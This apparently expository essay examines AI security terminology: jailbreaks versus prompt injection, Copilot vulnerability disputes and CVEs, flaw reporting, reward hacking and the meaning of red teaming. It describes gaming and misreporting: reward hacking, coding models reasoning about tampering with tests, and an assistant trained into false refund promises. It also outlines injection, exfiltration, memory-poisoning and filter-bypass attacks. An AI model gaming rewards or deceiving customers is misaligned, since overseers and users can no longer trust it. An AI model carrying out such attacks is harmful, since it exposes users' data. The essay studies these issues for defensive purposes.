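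There is little evidence yet on how well such designs work in practice. The 2026 OWASP list was the first to draw on incident records. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a security vendor, describes the method. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote of practitioners counted for the rest. Prompt injection ranked first overall but would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone.

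OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which companies fight injection so hard that few successful cases reach the databases. This may be true, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried, or if most injections happened in one company's private application, like the shop's, and nobody published them. Invicti concludes that the defences are working, but these figures can't establish that. They also don't separate companies that filter messages from companies that limit what the assistant can do, so the case for limits rests mainly on logic. If the order system blocks access to other customers' addresses, an attacker can't get them through the assistant, even by fooling the model completely.

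### Jailbreaks

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean a jailbreak, which gets a model past its trained refusals. *What is an LLM jailbreak* (Physea Labs, 2026) notes that the word "jailbreak" comes from phones, whose owners jailbreak them to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. The word fits language models in one respect, because the user is also getting around limits the maker chose. But a jailbroken phone stays unlocked until something restores the limits, whereas a jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model and may unlock only one answer.

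That difference mattered in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all users to comply. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the reason to be a jailbreak, and that it had seen at most a narrow one. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report on it, said that Fable had refused to review some code for security issues but complied when researchers asked it to "fix this code", and that they had then turned the results into test scripts by hand. She considered this normal defensive work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, and the government's letter gave no details. Still, a reader who associates "jailbreak" with an unlocked phone would imagine something much bigger than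 a reworded request.

In March 2024 Willison tried to separate the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". He wrote that jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted text to untrusted text. Without that joining, there is no prompt injection. He thought the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, although in theory a model could help someone commit a crime. The harm from an injection depends on what the application can do. Sander Schulhoff, who later worked on the study of 12 defences, had reached a similar view a month earlier. *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (Schulhoff, 2024) explains that he had thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind.

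OWASP uses the classification that Schulhoff gave up. Its 2025 list, as Real Python reports, defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, also classifies jailbreaking as prompt injection. This makes some sense, since both attacks work through text that the model should not obey. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives more weight to who the attacker is. It classes jailbreaks as direct attacks by the person using the model and puts indirect prompt injection, where a third party plants the text, in a separate class. It also notes that the user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

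| | Who writes the text | Whose limits fail | Who usually loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The model developer's | The developer, or a third party if the answer helps a criminal |
| Direct injection (case B) | The user | The shop's | The shop |
| Indirect injection (case C) | An outsider | The shop's | Another customer |

Willison's test doesn't fully separate cases by who is harmed either. It groups cases B and C together because the shop's software joins outside text to its own instructions in both. He also concedes that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Some chatbots keep part of their safety rules in text that the developer adds to each conversation, so a user can jailbreak them by prompt injection. The most useful question for working out who gets hurt is whether the person who wrote the text is also using the assistant.

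Using one name for all three rows can lead a shop to buy the wrong protection. Pillar Security complains that some products promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which kind. Willison gives the example of a filter trained on jailbreaks, which may block a user who wraps a request for a dangerous recipe in a sentimental story but let through an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. Nothing in that email is offensive or forbidden, and an employee might send the same request to a colleague. Willison has also seen people dismiss prompt injection because they dislike censored models and assume that any protection must mean more refusals, but a less censored assistant would not help the customer whose address leaks in case C.

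## When does a model failure count as a vulnerability?

A researcher who got the shop's assistant to leak an address, as in case C, would normally report the leak as a vulnerability. The leak meets the strict definition, which requires a breach of a stated security policy, because the shop has promised its customers to keep their addresses private. The definition is harder to apply when someone gets a chatbot to write an insult, because often nobody has decided whether that chatbot may write insults.

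### Models without a policy

In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) call the notion of an AI vulnerability "nebulous". Their program, also called garak, works like the scanners that security staff use to look for openings in a network. It can send a model thousands of prompts, and it checks the replies with a keyword search or a trained classifier. Each set of prompts targets one kind of failure, such as writing malware, finishing a sentence with a slur or stating something false.

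Derczynski and colleagues start from a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues, which traced attacks on models to conflicts between the application's builder, its user and the text that outside tools supply. They argue that nobody can override the builder's wishes unless the builder has made them known. They conclude that a model without a policy has no failures to find, and that getting such a model to produce hostile text "may be bad form, but it is not a security issue".

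In one of their experiments, they trained a small model to elicit toxic language from other models and used a classifier to judge the replies. The toxicity rate was 2.9% for GPT-4 and 5.7% for Wizard uncensored, a model whose maker had removed refusals from its training examples. The 2.9% is a failure rate because OpenAI had rules against such output. The 5.7% only describes the uncensored model's behavior, unless someone uses it in a product that prohibits toxic language.

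A written policy is less necessary for judging whether a failure is a vulnerability when the failure involves stolen data than when it involves offensive text. Makers of photo viewers don't write down that opening a picture must not give a stranger control of the computer, yet every security specialist would call that a vulnerability. Specialists often don't need a written policy because they share enough assumptions about data and control, but they share fewer assumptions about text. For example, producing a slur is a failure in a homework helper, while a tool that trains moderators to recognise slurs has to produce some.

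A false statement can also become a security problem once an adversary finds a way to exploit it. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An adversary who notices can register one of the invented names, upload malicious code under it and wait for programmers to install it. garak tests whether models recommend nonexistent packages. The model's mistake is the same before and after the adversary notices it, but it has to be predictable enough to exploit.

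### What programmers expect from a vulnerability

A programmer who hears that her product has a vulnerability expects a distinct fault that she can reproduce, find in the code and fix. She also expects to know who is responsible for fixing it. The leak in case C only partly meets these expectations.

The hidden instruction would probably work in many wordings. If each wording counts as a separate vulnerability, the shop has more than anyone could list. The vulnerability could instead be the model's tendency to follow outside text, in which case the shop has only one and shares it with nearly every other product built on a language model. Derczynski and colleagues count the first way and think it is impossible to know all the vulnerabilities of even a single model.

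Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses in the Copilot assistant, accepts only vulnerabilities that can be reproduced on the latest version, but a leak may take many attempts to reproduce. If a hidden instruction works 2% of the time, an employee who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work. She would need 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, an advisory from the security firm Tenable, describes a coding assistant that obeyed instructions in a file's name and reports that the method did not work on every attempt. This inconsistency doesn't disqualify the finding, but a report that gives a success rate is much easier to check.

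As in case A, the fault is not in any line of the model, but a programmer can sometimes change a step in the software around it. For example, the coding assistant's software added file names to the user's prompt. In the shop, the order system lets the assistant look up any customer.

Microsoft (2025) accepts that indirect prompt injection is a risk whenever an attacker controls part of what a model reads, but a company can still close the routes by which stolen data leaves. One well-known route is a web image whose address contains the data. When the assistant's window loads the image, the data reaches the attacker. Blocking outside images stops that leak, although the model remains just as easy to deceive.

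It is also often unclear who is responsible for a failure. Tenable tested GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's code editor, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft asks researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but someone who sees only Copilot's answers can't easily tell whether the model or Microsoft's software is at fault. The word *vulnerability* generally fits an application better than the model inside it.

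### The Copilot dispute

In January 2026, security engineer John Russell publicised four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had refused to treat as vulnerabilities. The security vendor TecnetOne describes both sides on its blog. Direct and indirect prompt injection could make Copilot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that Microsoft adds to each conversation. Russell could get forbidden file types past the upload filter by converting them to base64, which represents any file as plain text, and then rebuilding them inside the session. He could also run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

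Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click*. TecnetOne reports that Microsoft said the findings crossed no security boundary, affected only the user's own session and gave nobody data or powers they shouldn't have.

Other commentators defended Microsoft by arguing that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, so the findings reflected a known limitation. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs. If so, that is a good answer to the claim that nobody can prevent this behaviour, although a few refusals prove little about a model whose output varies. It doesn't answer Microsoft's own argument, which was about harm. A limitation that all models share can still be a vulnerability in a product that gives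 the model access to private data, so the popular framing of the dispute as "vulnerability or AI limitation" is a false choice.

The findings should be judged separately. According to TecnetOne's summary, OWASP says a leaked system prompt matters if it contains sensitive data or if the product relies on it to enforce security. A leak would be serious if the shop had put a staff password in its assistant's instructions, but not if it revealed only an instruction to be polite. Russell's commands ran in an isolated environment, which is meant to let code run without reaching anything else. His finding would have been much stronger if he had escaped that environment.

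Russell's strongest case is the upload filter, because Microsoft had set a restriction and he got round it. Whether the bypass is a vulnerability depends on what the filter protects. It is one if the filter keeps dangerous files away from other people's systems. If the file never leaves Russell's session, the ineffective filter is a defect worth fixing, but not a vulnerability.

Microsoft's standard predates the debate. Its bounty rules exclude system prompt leaks and injections that affect only the attacker, and their revision history shows no change to the list of exclusions after September 2025. But Microsoft wrote the rules itself, and they leave some cases unclear. One expert in the debate described hidden text in a Word document that made Copilot behave erratically and crash. These failures harm the person who opens the document, not the attacker, even though no data leaks.

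### Copilot failures with CVE numbers

Other Copilot failures did enter the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the main public catalogue of security weaknesses. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe a voluntary, international effort that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a record, so that people know they are discussing the same one. The list had about 327,000 records when Infosecurity Magazine published *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). An entry doesn't mean that criminals have used the weakness.

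More than 530 organisations can issue CVE identifiers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Microsoft is one of them and issues identifiers for its own products, so the lack of a CVE number for Russell's findings reflected Microsoft's judgement, not that of an independent body.

EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, has the identifier CVE-2025-32711. It let an attacker steal data through Copilot by sending the victim an email, without the victim clicking on anything. CoSnitch, which the security firm Varonis reported to Microsoft in December 2025, has the identifier CVE-2026-24301. A specially written link could make Copilot run the attacker's prompt and send out the victim's data. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch also let a hostile web page plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory if the victim asked Copilot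 to summarise the page. Those instructions would survive a change of password. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch in August 2026.

EchoLeak, CoSnitch and some of Russell's findings all used prompt injection, but in EchoLeak and CoSnitch the attacker got somebody else's data. In its published classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates prompt injection as most serious when an attacker can take another user's data, or act for that user, without a click. Microsoft states in the same document that extracting a system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". The company was willing to fix prompt injections. In the month of its dispute with Russell, it repaired another Varonis finding that exposed a victim's name, location and chat history after one click, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026).

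This test works well for Copilot but would not suit every product. The customer in case B harms the shop that runs the assistant, but no other user. If the shop copied Microsoft's rule about "users other than the attacker", it could not count the customer's trick as a vulnerability, even though the trick costs it money.

CoSnitch also gives some support to worries about leaks of internal information. According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, Copilot's answers to the researchers' questions revealed the flaw. Details about how an assistant works can be harmless alone and still lead someone to a serious weakness. But so can server names and error messages in ordinary software, and Microsoft's bounty excludes most of those as well.

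Fixing one route has not stopped researchers from finding others. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, collectively named ReLeak. Customers can use a CVE number to identify a particular leak and learn when it is closed, but closing more leaks does not show that the underlying weakness is gone.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* report that a working group drafted guidance on when weaknesses in AI products should receive CVE identifiers. The guidance covered prompt injection and bugs in which loading a saved model file can run an attacker's code. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The title of NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* states this position more firmly.

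This makes sense for case C, where the most reliable repair is in the order system. It works less well for a jailbreak that succeeds against several companies' models. Separate entries for each application would hide their shared cause, and a jailbreak in a plain chatbot with no data to steal might get no entry.

### Reporting flaws instead

Some researchers want reporting systems to accept failures before anyone decides whether they are vulnerabilities. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed this in 2024 in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, and Shayne Longpre and others developed the idea in 2025. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then built a reporting form around it in *FLARE-AI* (2026).

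The paper defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The word "implicit" extends the definition to models that have no written policy, which are a difficulty for garak, but it leaves more room for argument about what the policy is. All three of the shop's failures are flaws under this definition. Oddly, the paper defines *hazard* and *vulnerability* identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and says only that safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second. This leaves out the adversary, although the form includes a question about one.

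The case for a wider category is based partly on a survey of 12 reporting systems. Some accept only vulnerabilities, and others only incidents that have already happened. Their forms have from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems allow anonymous reports. A researcher who finds a weakness that affects several companies' models usually has to complete a separate form for each.

It is also often unclear where to report a failure. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 39% either dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive any. Another 44% had a policy that did not mention AI. Vendors and researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, but most incidents involved harmful content. One of Microsoft's triage guides for machine learning covers only malicious failures, although the research behind it also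 covered accidental ones. Case A therefore falls outside the guide.

The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. Reporters can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the system stores no copy by default.

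Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some of the security researchers among them used prototypes of the form to report real flaws they had found earlier. They complained that some terms were ambiguous and that some questions had no "unknown" option, and the designers then fixed these problems. This is evidence that people can fill in the form. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues list those measurements as future work.

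Counting more failures as vulnerabilities may also overwhelm the people who handle reports. Suppose a security team receives 100 reports a week, the most it can read, and 20 of them describe real vulnerabilities. If 400 complaints about the model's wording join the same queue, and the team reads 100 of the 500 at random, it will find only about four of the 20.

The existing systems have little capacity to spare. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that software developers were struggling with a large volume of vulnerability reports, some of them completely inaccurate. By then, GitHub alone had issued more than 7,000 CVE identifiers that year. Participants quoted in the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) described sharply higher workloads, more effort spent separating real findings from noise, and limited relief from automation. These are ordinary vulnerability reports,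 so the strain they cause isn't evidence against flaw reporting itself, but it does make the worry about overloading these systems reasonable.

FLARE-AI sorts reports at the start and sends them to different places, which should help if security teams and content teams really do keep separate queues. However, the question about bad intent is a weak filter, because an imaginative reporter can nearly always answer yes. In case A, a dishonest customer could keep asking about headphones until the assistant promised sixty days, then demand that the shop honour the promise. Sending one report to many recipients also saves the reporter time but takes up the recipients' time. A sensible trial would measure how many of the reports each team receives lead to a repair, as well as how many reports people submit.

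### Two meanings of "exploit"

People in computer security often share the exploits they use against systems. For example, contributors add exploits for new vulnerabilities to Metasploit, a public framework. Derczynski and colleagues designed garak so that people could add new tests in the same way.

AI researchers also use the verb "exploit" for something a model does during training. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of the model's outputs a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. When a model gets high scores in a way its developers did not want, researchers call this reward hacking and say that the model "exploits" the scoring rule.

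In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's points as the reward. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing the race. The program learned to drive in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. It scored higher than human players on average without completing the course.

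The same could happen in the shop if it trained its assistant on customers' ratings. Suppose customers give an honest refusal of a late refund two stars on average and a false promise of the money five, because they rate the assistant before they discover the truth. Training would then make false promises more common, even though no customer had lied to the assistant or hidden any text, and nobody had broken into anything.

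The word *exploit* is useful here because it conveys that the scoring rule has a gap and that the behaviour is not an occasional slip. Training works a little like an adversary who tries many things and repeats whatever works, so even a rare trick can become common once it earns a high score. Developers who think this way will look for gaps in a scoring rule before they train on it, much as a security team attacks its own product.

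The word wrongly suggests that somebody broke a rule. The boat did what the reward encouraged, and OpenAI's mistake was choosing that reward. The word also suggests an intruder whom better defences could keep out, but access controls would not help the shop, which needs to change what it rewards or check the promises against its refund policy. "Hacking" adds a hint of deliberate cheating, which does not fit a program that did not know it was in a race. The term better fits coding models that have written in their reasoning that they would tamper with a test instead of fixing the program.

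Both meanings can apply to the same failure. Once customers learn that the assistant promises refunds to anyone who sounds unhappy, some will pretend to be unhappy. They are then exploiting, in the security sense, a weakness caused by reward hacking. Blocking those customers would protect the shop from them, but the assistant would keep making false promises to honest customers.

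## What does "red teaming" mean when the target is a model?

The shop wants to find failures like these before its customers do, so it asks two firms to quote for red teaming. The first firm offers to act like thieves. Its staff will send the assistant messages with hidden text, phone employees pretending to be from head office, and time how long anyone takes to notice that customers' addresses are leaking. The second firm offers to type several thousand prompts into the assistant and count the answers that are false, offensive or against the shop's rules. Each firm uses the term as its own field does. The second is much more likely to find the invented refund rule in case A, but only the first will test whether anyone at the shop notices a leak.

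### War games and break-ins

The "red" in "red teaming" may come from Prussia or from the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) gives the simpler explanation that the enemy in American Cold War exercises was the Soviet Union. The term itself is American, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites two histories of the practice that date its formal use to the 1960s, when a US military "red team" modelled Soviet behaviour and a "blue team" represented the United States.

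Some red teams never attack anything. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army created a school at Fort Leavenworth where officers learn to question assumptions and argue for alternatives that nobody else in the group supports. A team trained this way might only read a plan and explain what the planners missed.

Computer security took up the more literal version of red teaming. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered it in the 1980s, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems. Khlaaf describes the modern purpose as a realistic test of whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, and whether its defences hold. Before starting, the team and the organisation agree on rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains that these rules set the scope of the exercise,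 the adversary to imitate, and the legal position of the team members, since they will be trying to break in.

### Two papers from 2022

Two AI companies brought the term "red teaming" to language models within a few months of each other. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a DeepMind chatbot built on the large language model Gopher. They had a second copy of Gopher write half a million test questions by continuing the text "List of questions to ask someone". A smaller model trained to recognise offensive text then flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers, or 3.7%.

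The researchers then trained the question writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the chatbot's answer was offensive. The share of offensive answers rose to over 40%, but the question writer now mostly repeated one approach that worked reliably. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

That question is ordinary because Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed questions that resemble what users might type, unlike the nonsense strings that gradient-based searches produce. They used "red teaming" for the whole process of finding where a model behaves harmfully, whether or not the person asking means any harm.

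For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". At each turn, the model gave two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers considered "harmful" too subjective to define, so they left that judgment to the workers. The resulting public dataset contains 38,961 attacks. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them, so the dataset mostly reflects what those workers thought to try.

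The workers aimed 17,739 of these attacks, nearly half, at a single model. Anthropic needed that many because it was using the workers' choices to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is. It then used the scores to build two kinds of system. The first wrote 16 replies and showed only the best-scoring ones. It was the hardest to attack at every model size, though often because its replies were evasive. Anthropic trained the second on the scores with reinforcement learning, and it became harder to attack as model size increased. Unlike a security red team, which gives its host a report, this one also supplied data for making the models safer.

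### Hackers at a games board

DEF CON is a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. In 2022, the founder of its AI Village, a group for people interested in AI and security, put an image generator on a demonstration table there. One visitor asked it for "good nurses" and got pictures that were not safe for work. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, written by the founder, treats this as typical of the biggest risk from generative AI, that a model may do something harmful in response to an innocent request.

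The organisers wanted to build a contest around such failures, and Anthropic's paper gave them something respectable to show people. Then ChatGPT came out, and thousands of people began posting its mistakes. Lawyers and publicists at the AI companies saw the organisers as more people doing the same, and by the end of January 2023 they had cancelled the event. A successful trial with college students in March and the support of the White House revived it.

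In August 2023, 2,244 people took part in a public red-teaming exercise, exchanging 164,208 messages with models in 17,469 conversations, according to the organisers' figures in Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023), a White House official, called it the first public assessment of its kind. Players chose challenges from a *Jeopardy!*-style board. KQED reported that they earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a political figure or event from history, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. One of the easier challenges was called "bad math". Players did not know which company's model they were using, and the organisers agreed to wait six months before disclosing the findings.

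The next year's contest was stricter. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how players tested a single model against its model card, a document that sets out how the model should behave. A flaw was any behaviour that significantly violated the card, and players had to show that their input was statistically likely to cause it, so a single screenshot was no longer enough. The card also provided the written policy that garak's designers thought a test needs.

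At that conference, CSET found that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for "prompt-based adversarial testing". Most visitors from a security background still took "red teaming" to mean breaking into networks, so the meaning depended partly on where at the conference the term was used. The newer usage has lasted. *What Counts as Attack Success?*, a paper from November 2026, is subtitled "Evaluating Harmfulness in Red Teaming LLMs".

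### What the model version leaves out

| | Security red team | Model red team |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An organisation, including its computers, buildings and staff | A model, often without the product around it |
| Adversary | A particular kind of attacker, such as a thief or a foreign agency | Anyone from a hostile user to someone with an ordinary question |
| Secrecy | Most of the defenders usually don't know it is happening | The testers may not know which model they are testing |
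| Defenders | Staff who try to notice the attack and stop it | Usually nobody during the test, though developers may retrain the model later |
| Result | An account of how far the team got and who noticed | A collection of bad outputs, often with an attack success rate |

Red teaming practice varies, whether the target is an organization or a model. In security, for example, attackers and defenders work together openly in "purple teaming". But an exercise can't show whether staff would notice an intruder if they already expect one, so secrecy matters much more when the target is an organization.

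The absence of defenders matters most. Suppose a hidden instruction like the one in case C works 2% of the time, each success yields one address, and a thief sends one message a minute. If the shop's staff notice and switch the assistant off within an hour, the thief gets about one address. If they take 30 days, he gets about 860. Retraining the model until the instruction works only 1% of the time would still leave him with about 430. A test that only counts bad outputs can measure the improvement from 2% to 1%, but not how quickly the staff would notice and switch the assistant off.

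### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues examined what AI developers had done under the name "red teaming". They found public accounts of six exercises: tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus the 2023 contest at DEF CON. Some had narrow goals, such as investigating risks to national security, while others had the broad goal of finding anything "harmful". The testers were hand-picked experts in some exercises, crowdworkers or conference visitors in others, and language models for Gopher.

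Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months, but crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. People with that little time tended to return to whatever kind of bad output was easy to get, so harder problems may have gone untested. Only half of the reports gave specific examples of what the testers found, and none gave the full cost.

Every red-teaming exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed found problems that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which is a good argument for red teaming. None led to a decision not to release the model, but that finding is weaker than it looks, because they searched for published reports, and a company that shelves a model after a bad test has little reason to publish one. Their more convincing worry is that companies can use red teaming as a stamp of approval, announcing that they tested a model without saying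 what they found or whether they fixed anything.

They also surveyed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 studied only risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 studied only risks that everyone was assumed to agree about, such as leaks of private data. Another 14 covered both, and two covered neither. The methods ranged from typing prompts by hand to poisoning a model's training data, so the imagined adversary was sometimes a person prompting the model and sometimes one who could interfere with its training.

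Some of this variety comes from the survey itself, because the researchers searched for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming" and so counted work whose authors may never have called it red teaming. The two kinds of risk are also less distinct than they look in the survey's numbers. The researchers class phishing emails as something a model should never write, but companies need examples to train their staff to spot phishing, and so do security red teams for their own work.

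The people who use the term provide better evidence that it was unclear. In December 2023, NIST asked for public advice on testing AI, after a US executive order had defined "AI red-teaming" very broadly. Feffer and colleagues read the replies, in which even companies with years of experience asked for clearer guidance. Google complained that people often use the term as a "catch-all" for AI safety testing, which it thought was confusing and possibly harmful. OpenAI and Mozilla, among others, wanted NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole system around it.

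Respondents also disagreed about who should have access to a company's models and who should be able to make their flaws public, and no definition would settle that dispute. Google wanted rules to require outside testers only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and argued that most findings need not become public. Mozilla and other civil society groups wanted independent testers involved routinely. A vague term makes the disagreement easier to miss, since both sides can say that they support red teaming.

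Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming may be a valuable "big-tent idea", but that offering it as the answer to every safety worry "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They propose questions for anyone planning an exercise. Which version of the model will the team test, and against what threat? Do the testers have the resources a real adversary would have? Who is responsible for repairs? The shop could learn a lot by sending these questions to the two firms.

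### Would "stress testing" be more honest?

Khlaaf objected to the term in 2023, before most of this happened. Khlaaf argued that the language model work explores the harm a model might do, which is a safety question, rather than measuring how ready the model is to withstand hostile input, which would be a security question. The people doing this work, Khlaaf said, then quietly update the model. Engineers already use the terms "boundary testing" and "stress testing" for trying unusual inputs to find unknown failures. The name "red teaming" comes from a more demanding exercise, so Khlaaf's general worry about false assurance applies here too.

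"Stress testing" is an accurate description of the Gopher experiment, where a program asked half a million questions and nobody was defending anything. It fits the crowdworkers a little less well, because they were trying to make the model fail and could change tactics when an attempt didn't work. The adaptive opponent is the part of red teaming that carried over to models, and the term "stress testing" leaves it out.

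The replacement terms have implications too. To test a boundary, an engineer needs to know where it is. The shop can test its refund software on day 14 and day 15 because the rule changes between them. Nobody can list such boundaries for everything a customer might say, and Ganguli and colleagues did not even define the harm they were looking for. A bank customer who has heard of "stress tests" might find that term just as reassuring.

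It is hard to tell whether the name "red teaming" has misled anyone. Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies often advertise new products as red-teamed, and that OpenAI did so prominently when it announced its video generator Sora in early 2024. But companies would presumably advertise their testing under any name, because customers and regulators want to hear about it. Nobody seems to have studied this by describing the same test to two groups of people, calling it "red teaming" for one and "stress testing" for the other, and asking both how safe they think the product is.

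### Testers who pretend to be ordinary

The broad meaning has advantages, as the DEF CON contest shows. Its organisers, Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury, write in *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* that they wanted more people to learn how to evaluate language models. The players included 220 community college students and others from groups that technology companies seldom consult early. Including them helped with a problem that arose at a trial event at Howard University, where the founder of AI Village could not grade several entries because he lacked the cultural background to judge them. Most of these players would have had no role in a conventional security exercise, and hackers might not have queued for the contest if it had been called stress testing.

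Microsoft has done the most to defend a broad meaning of "red teaming" through its own work. Its AI red team started in 2018 with conventional security weaknesses and attacks on older machine learning models, and by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) says that the team does not assume bad intent. Its testers sometimes play a scammer and sometimes an ordinary person who runs into a failure by accident. If both end up with the same harmful content, the paper considers the accident "probably worse", and it criticizes most research for overlooking such cases.

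In one operation, the testers asked an image generator for scenes with "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning anyone's gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and recorded by hand whether the model had drawn men or women. In another, they posed to a chatbot as someone who was grieving or thinking of self-harm. In a third, which was ordinary security work, they found that a video application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and that a specially written file could give an attacker access to internal resources. The developers updated the tool and isolated it from the network.

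Only the last of these ended with the kind of repair a security engineer expects. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that harmful answers are harder to reproduce and explain than conventional vulnerabilities.

The team records all its operations in one format, based partly on catalogues of attacks, and it fits some cases badly. The entry for the chatbot test lists the actor as "Distressed user" and one of the tactics as "Defense Evasion", although a grieving person who asks for help isn't evading any defences. The label probably didn't harm the test, but a product team that read only the tactics might try to block such users instead of improving the chatbot's replies, as it should.

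Microsoft's practice addresses the complaint that red teaming is too narrow. It doesn't really address Khlaaf's objection, because tests with innocent users are safety tests by almost anyone's definition. But it suggests that one team can do both security and safety testing well if it records who it is pretending to be in each test.

### Two plans for reform

In 2025 two groups proposed to repair red teaming by returning to different older traditions. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question assumptions, as the army school teaches. They think security specialists and AI developers have both reduced red teaming to looking for ways to break things. They also think testing a finished model comes too late, so they propose red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement, with separate tests of the model itself. A team at the first stage would ask whether the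 problem needs AI at all.

This would have helped the shop. Someone at the design stage might have asked why an assistant that answers questions about headphones can look up every customer's address, which would have been more useful than trying many clever prompts. But the proposal is so broad that it would cover most of what other companies call risk management. Majumdar and colleagues themselves compare red teaming to acceptance testing, the final check before a customer takes delivery of software. If lawyers, managers and ethicists are all red teaming from the first meeting onwards, an outsider learns even less than before from the claim "we red teamed it".

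Sinha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the survey of 104 papers, by contrast narrow the term. They define a red team as one that imitates adversaries, so they think AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of security red teaming. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing on terms beforehand, scanning the system or exploiting ordinary software. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component.

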